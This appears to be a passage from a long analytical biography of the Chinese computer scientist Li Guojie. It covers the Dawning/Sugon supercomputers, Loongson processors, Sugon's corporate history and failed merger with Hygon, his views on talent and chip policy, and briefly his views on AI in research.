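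Nebulae, built for a new national centre in Shenzhen, got most of its speed from Nvidia graphics processors. These have hundreds of simple arithmetic units and do far more calculations per second than an ordinary processor, but they have to wait for data from the main processors' memory over a slower link. Nebulae therefore reached only 43 per cent of its peak speed in the test, compared with 77 per cent for Dawning 5000A. It would have ranked first in the world by peak speed, ahead of the American Jaguar.

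Between 2004 and 2010 the measured speed of Dawning's best machine rose almost 160-fold, while that of the world's fastest rose about 50-fold. Part of the gain came from spending, since anyone with the money could buy the chips, and part came from good engineering, since few companies could make thousands of them work together. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *National Knowledge Innovation Program* lists Dawning and Loongson among the programme's achievements, along with Shenteng, a rival line of supercomputers from Lenovo.

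ICT intended to use its Loongson processors in Dawning computers. In 2003 Clendenin reported that the makers of Loongson 2 hoped to sell it to Dawning for servers. Eight years later Hu and colleagues still expected the next Dawning supercomputer to use the Loongson 3B. The Register's *Godson* (2011) raised the question of how the world would react when Chinese supercomputers did without American chips. Later that year Sunway BlueLight, 14th on the November 2011 TOP500 list, did so with the ShenWei, a Chinese processor designed outside ICT.

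### Was it worth making processors?

Many Chinese computer scientists had doubted from the start that the country should make its own processors. Foreign chips were better and cheaper, and a company could earn money sooner by writing software for them. Xiao and Zhai, who admire Loongson, concede that buying foreign chips was the better choice in the 1990s on market grounds alone.

Gao Qingshi, a chief researcher at ICT, criticized catching up more generally in *Source Innovation and Ten Problems in the Computer Field in the 21st Century* (2001). Gao argued that a follower imports parts and slowly learns to make them, but by then the leader has moved to a new generation and the skill is out of date. Gao wanted China to focus on inventions that create new industries. The article appeared two months after the first Loongson announcement, and Loongson's record fits the warning fairly well, because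 the team learned fast but each chip was several years behind a foreign product.

Under Li, ICT answered with a rule drawn from its work on the Dawning computers. If the state urgently needed a technology and foreign governments restricted its sale, the institute should start work as soon as it had the minimum of people, equipment and money. The rule covered high-performance computers, processors and optical components. A chip developed for this purpose has to be good enough to keep essential systems running if imports stop, even if it can't compete with Intel's on the open market. A team needs years of practice before it can make one.

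In a 2018 essay, Li limited the argument to critical chips that a foreign government could withhold. China was then importing chips worth more than 260 billion dollars a year, and he wrote that it could not replace them all and did not need to. This position is easier to defend than full self-sufficiency, but it leaves open which chips are critical, and chipmakers have an interest in having their own products counted among them.

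Li helped to decide where state money went. According to his 2022 essay, he drafted the proposal for a national programme on core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software. The programme was one of 16 large projects in the state's plan for science and technology from 2006 to 2020. Jiang Shangzhou, an official who led the group choosing the projects, had asked Li to write the proposal. Li was well qualified to write it, but he was also directing the institute that designed Loongson.

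The sceptics were right about Loongson's commercial performance throughout Li's directorship. CGTN, a state broadcaster sympathetic to the project, calls Loongson's overall results up to 2010 "not significant" and reports that it made its first profit in 2015, after adjusting its choice of products. The security case for Loongson was harder to judge by 2011, because American companies were still selling Dawning all the processors it wanted.

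### The China Computer Federation

In April 2004 the China Computer Federation (CCF), the national professional society for computing, elected Li president. He served two terms, until 2011. The society launched a monthly magazine, *Communications of the CCF*, in 2005, and Li wrote its opening editorial, which ICT lists as "Promoting Independent Innovation in Computer Science and Technology". Promoting independent innovation was also the theme of his work at the institute. The society later made him honorary president, and he still used that title in a January 2025 essay. In 2025 he was also associate editor-in-chief of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*.

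Li's assessment of Chinese computing was more modest than the institute's publicity. In *Some Views on Bringing in High-Level Talent*, a talk he gave in December 2011, eleven months after stepping down as director, he placed the country's computer technology and its researchers at the front of the second tier, ahead of other developing countries but not yet among the leaders. As evidence, he noted that of the more than 500 fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society in the field, about 20 were ethnic Chinese and none worked in mainland China. Several had studied there and left, including Han Jiawei, a USTC graduate who taught at the University of Illinois, where Li had been a postdoctoral researcher before returning to China.

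## Sugon, teaching and public writing, 2011 to 2026

When Sun Ninghui took over as director in January 2011, Li stayed at ICT as its chief scientist. In 2012 he also became dean of computing at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. He still held both posts in November 2023, at 80, according to *Honorary College Master Guojie Li* (2023), a profile from the Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology (SUAT). He was also honorary president of CCF and honorary master of one of SUAT's colleges.

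Biographies disagree about when Li became a fellow of The World Academy of Sciences, which elects scientists mainly from developing countries. SUAT's profile gives 2001 and others give 2011. The earlier year is more likely, because the profile uses the name "Third World Academy of Sciences", which the academy dropped in 2004. This is weak evidence, since Chinese writers still often use the old name.

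### Sugon under Li

The Dawning company, now called Sugon in English, went public in 2014 with Li as chairman. The listed company was legally a newer one, which ICT and four other investors had set up in Tianjin in 2006. According to Sugon's bond announcement of August 2026, the company sold 75 million new shares at 5.29 yuan each, a quarter of all its shares after the sale, and trading began in Shanghai on 6 November. The sale raised about 397 million yuan, or 65 million dollars. Two more share issues and a convertible bond raised another 7.3 billion yuan by the end of 2020.

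Li Jun, whose surname is written with a different Chinese character from Li Guojie's, was already Sugon's president in July 2014, when Science and Technology Daily reported his plans for the company. He wanted Sugon to run computing centres for city governments as well as sell machines, and he called supercomputing and cloud computing twins. Because a president ran daily business, it is hard to tell which of Sugon's decisions in these years were Li Guojie's own.

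Sugon also became the largest shareholder in Hygon, which designs server processors. Hygon's processors run the same programs as Intel's because the American chipmaker AMD licensed a design to its Chinese partners in 2016. Customers could keep their existing software, which they could not do with a Loongson. In his 2022 essay, Li gave Hygon the same credit as Loongson and Dawning, although Hygon's first processors were based on an American design.

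In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Sugon and Hygon on its Entity List, citing national security. American companies now needed a licence to sell them American technology. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from investing in Sugon and other companies that the Defense Department had linked to the Chinese military. The department named Sugon again on a new list in October 2022.

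The 2019 decision bears on the old argument about whether ICT should have made processors at all. A cut-off was still only a forecast when Li stepped down as director, but eight years later it happened to the company he chaired. Sugon turned to Hygon for processors, however, so the episode is better evidence for Li's view of the risk than for the decision to spend money on Loongson.

Hygon did not make the company independent of foreign suppliers either. The 2025 plan to merge Hygon and Sugon included a warning to investors that parts of the business still needed advanced foreign components.

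### The change of chairman and the failed merger

Li Guojie left the chairmanship of Sugon some time between November 2023, when SUAT still called him chairman, and 6 May 2026, when a new board that did not include him elected Li Jun. Li Guojie had probably left the post by August 2025. All seven directors attended a board meeting that month, and Li Jun, described only as a director, presided. The notice of an April 2026 meeting has the same wording. A chairman who is present normally presides, though Li Guojie might have asked Li Jun to do it.

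It is therefore uncertain whether he was still chairman when Hygon and Sugon proposed their merger in mid-2025. Hygon was to absorb Sugon and give 0.5525 of its own shares for each Sugon share. The ratio came from average prices over 120 trading days, 143.46 yuan for Hygon and 72.05 yuan for Sugon, with 10 per cent added to Sugon's price. The offer valued Sugon at 116 billion yuan, or about 16 billion dollars.

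Sugon had higher sales than Hygon in 2024, at 13.1 billion yuan against 9.2 billion, but the stock market valued Hygon about three and a half times as highly. At the last closing prices before the plan, Sugon's 28 per cent stake in Hygon was worth 88 billion yuan, and the whole of Sugon was worth 91 billion. Investors usually discount a company that holds a large block of another's shares, but even allowing for that, they put very little value on the servers, storage and data centres that Sugon had built up under Li.

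According to the merger plan, AI servers now pack chips so densely that chip designers and server designers have to work together from the start. The plan cited Nvidia, which sells chips, complete systems and software as one product, and described Chinese suppliers as scattered, each strong in only one area. ICT approved the plan, but the companies dropped it in December 2025. DoNews reported that they said the market had changed and conditions were not yet right.

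ICT lost control of Sugon soon afterwards. In April 2026 Sugon told investors that the holding company through which ICT owned its shares was down to 14.68 per cent and could no longer decide who sat on the board. The loss of control was a late result of ICT's policy under Li of letting its stakes shrink.

Most of Sugon's large AI systems came after Li's time. In 2026 it supplied a national computing centre in Zhengzhou with three clusters of 10,000 accelerator cards each, and then one of 60,000. An accelerator card carries a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Sugon's *Action Plan for 2027* (2026) reports another system, Dawning 8000, with 100,000 Chinese-made cards.

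The same document reports revenue of 12.2 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 39 per cent from a year earlier, and profit of 1.7 billion yuan, up 79 per cent. Revenue had grown only slightly before that, from 14.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 15.0 billion in 2025. Sugon attributes the jump to strong demand for computing in China.

### Researchers who stayed abroad

In slides from December 2011, Li placed Chinese computing in the second tier and tried to explain why so few of the best researchers worked in China. He thought Chinese computer scientists had long followed and imitated foreign work, and had been doing research close to international standards for less than ten years. Scholars in China had started almost none of the field's influential new directions. He also criticised the habit of calling a result world-leading because it beat the published ones, since a company such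 as IBM might already have done the experiment without publishing it.

Of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2002, 92 per cent were still in the United States five years later, compared with 81 per cent of Indians and 55 per cent of Canadians. Since 1978 China had sent 1.92 million students and scholars abroad, of whom 630,000 had come back.

These numbers make the loss look somewhat more permanent than it was. Many of the 1.92 million had left recently and were still studying. Li also gave a return rate of 8 per cent for holders of American doctorates. He seems to have got this by subtracting the 92 per cent from 100, so it describes one year's graduates after five years, not over their whole careers. His slides show returns rising from 69,300 people in 2008 to 134,800 in 2010.

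Li defended the Thousand Talents Plan, a state programme begun in 2008 to recruit scientists and entrepreneurs from abroad. Its first six rounds had brought in 1,510 people, about 1,100 of them at the level of professor, 20 times as many as in the previous 30 years. In a survey, 86 per cent of employers said they were satisfied with the researchers. This is weak evidence of success, because the Communist Party department that ran the plan had commissioned the survey, and employers had little reason to complain about people they had chosen.

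He was more critical of the plan in his own field, computing, where it had not attracted a single fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery. Abroad, computing paid better than other sciences and offered plenty of good jobs. The plan also made candidates fill in a form and compete for a place, whereas Li thought the best people had to be invited. They would want to lead a large project, and an ordinary professorship would not tempt them. He thought an employer should find out how good a candidate was, then take the risk and commit all the support at once.

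Li also objected that the programme counted people who had already come home. Some had worked full-time in China for years, so "introducing" them again achieved little. He wanted the programme to publish the names of its judges, and institutes to hold returning and local researchers to the same standards. He wrote that a country that depended on recruiting from abroad could not become a leading power in the long run, so China had to train its own researchers.

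### Big data

In July 2012 Li proposed that the 973 Programme, the state's fund for basic research, should support work on big data, meaning collections of data too large or fast-changing for ordinary database software. ICT's list of his writings includes four articles on the subject from the next five months. "The Scientific Value of Big Data Research" appeared in the CCF magazine in September. In November he published an article on the state of research in the CAS bulletin and "The Big Problems of Big Data" in a science newspaper. "Building an Industrial Environment for Big Data" followed in December.

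Companies such as Google already treated big data as a business, and Li wanted the state to fund it as a science too. The timing fits his complaint of the previous December, because Chinese researchers had less to catch up on in such a young field.

### The lesson of ZTE

In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE had to stop most of its business within weeks. Li's essay on the affair appeared that summer, after some people had begun to demand that China immediately end its dependence on foreign chips.

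Li answered that this would take a long time, because patents and research money were not enough. A complicated product such as a processor gets better only when customers use it and report its faults. In the information industry the leading product tends to take the whole market, so a newcomer rarely gets customers who will put up with its faults. He concluded that competition alone would not lift a late-starting country to the top of an industry, and he believed that two centuries of industrial history supported this.

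Chinese makers of chips and software therefore needed buyers more than grants. Li proposed that government departments and state-owned companies serve as a protected home market, which he called a "base area", a term from the Communist Party's guerrilla years. Building up the software, suppliers and users around Chinese products might cost more than a trillion yuan.

The first Dawning computers support part of this argument, because they worked but could not run their customers' programs. However, if a state office must buy local products, their makers have less reason to improve them, which is a well-known drawback of protection. Li set no date or test for ending it. He was also chairman of a company that sold servers to public bodies.

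Li also complained that Chinese computing was top-heavy. Tencent and Alibaba were among the world's leading Internet companies, but the hardware and basic software they relied on came from abroad. A 2016 ranking of the world's 2,000 largest companies included 14 American chipmakers and 14 American software companies, but no Chinese company of either kind.

Li blamed the way universities and institutes judged researchers, by counting papers and honorary titles. Most computing talent went into AI and pattern recognition, where papers came easily, and too little went into processors and operating systems. Li was the dean of a computing school, and his own students faced this choice.

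### Strategic scientists and mature chips

Li wrote the 2022 essay in response to President Xi Jinping's call for more "strategic scientists". He used the term for people who know their field thoroughly, can judge what the country will need, and can lead a team through a hard project. He thought self-interest was the main obstacle. He wrote that participants in a planning meeting are supposed to decide how to build the house, but many come only to claim rooms for their own institutes. He also wanted the state to protect scientists who warn that a fashionable subject is a bubble.

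His main example was chip production. Many people in China believed that the most advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon, would by itself free the country from foreign control, and they were calling for it at any price.

A CAS survey found that a factory making chips at 14 nanometres, a label for the fineness of the process, uses 164 kinds of measuring equipment. China had not developed about three quarters of them, and for nearly half it either could not predict how long development would take or lacked the conditions to begin. Even a perfect lithography machine would not have filled these gaps. China could not soon make even equipment five generations behind the foreign leaders entirely by itself.

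CAS therefore recommended that for the next few years China concentrate on complete production lines at 55 to 28 nanometres, while continuing to develop finer processes. Li endorsed the recommendation. The older processes serve much of the market, including chips for cars and household appliances, and he expected that improving their quality and output would help more of the industry than a few advanced factories would.

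The survey is a strong argument against pinning all hopes on a single machine. The recommendation would help Li's own branch of the industry less, because competitive server and AI processors need processes finer than 28 nanometres. Sugon's suppliers would therefore still have depended on the slower part of the programme.

Li called himself an ordinary soldier of science and technology rather than a strategic scientist. In the same essay, he admitted that he had produced no major technical invention since returning to China. The admission fits what he did after 1987, although modesty is customary in such essays. He chose which machines to build, found the money and picked the people, while engineers such as Hu Weiwu and Sun Ninghui led much of the design work.

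### Artificial intelligence

In *AI for Research (AI4R)*, Li (2024) calls research with AI a fifth paradigm of science, after experiment, theory, computer simulation and the analysis of large data sets. He expects AI to enter every stage of research, and researchers to use probability more and rely more on shared platforms built around large models. He urges scientists in all fields to change how they work.

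He also expects AI to cope with combinatorial explosion, the subject of his doctoral thesis. Unlike branch and bound, a neural network can discard a group of solutions that looks unpromising, without proof. It can therefore search far larger trees, but it may miss the best answer.

In July 2026, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *Academician Li Guojie Takes Apart Three Core Questions of the AI Race* (2026), Li thought the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models, was unlikely to produce true general intelligence on its own. He saw trustworthy AI and computing equipment made entirely in China as the priorities now. Sugon, his old company, sells such equipment.

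The newspaper's one-sentence summary does not define trustworthy AI or name any risks. In *Trustworthiness Will Be AI's Next Deciding Factor*, Wang Chun (2026) traces the term's history in China to the computer scientist He Jifeng, who proposed in 2017 that developers build safety in from the start, partly with mathematical checks on how a system behaves. Wang lists risks including bias, invented answers and misuse, but Li may have had others in mind.

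By late 2026 AI was strong at mathematics. Wang quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who said it was very good at solving problems but basically used existing methods and had not really invented new ones. The leading models also add other methods to the Transformer, such as training by trial and error and using outside tools. Li could still be right that the Transformer is not enough by itself, but the models' success weakens the case for waiting for a different design.
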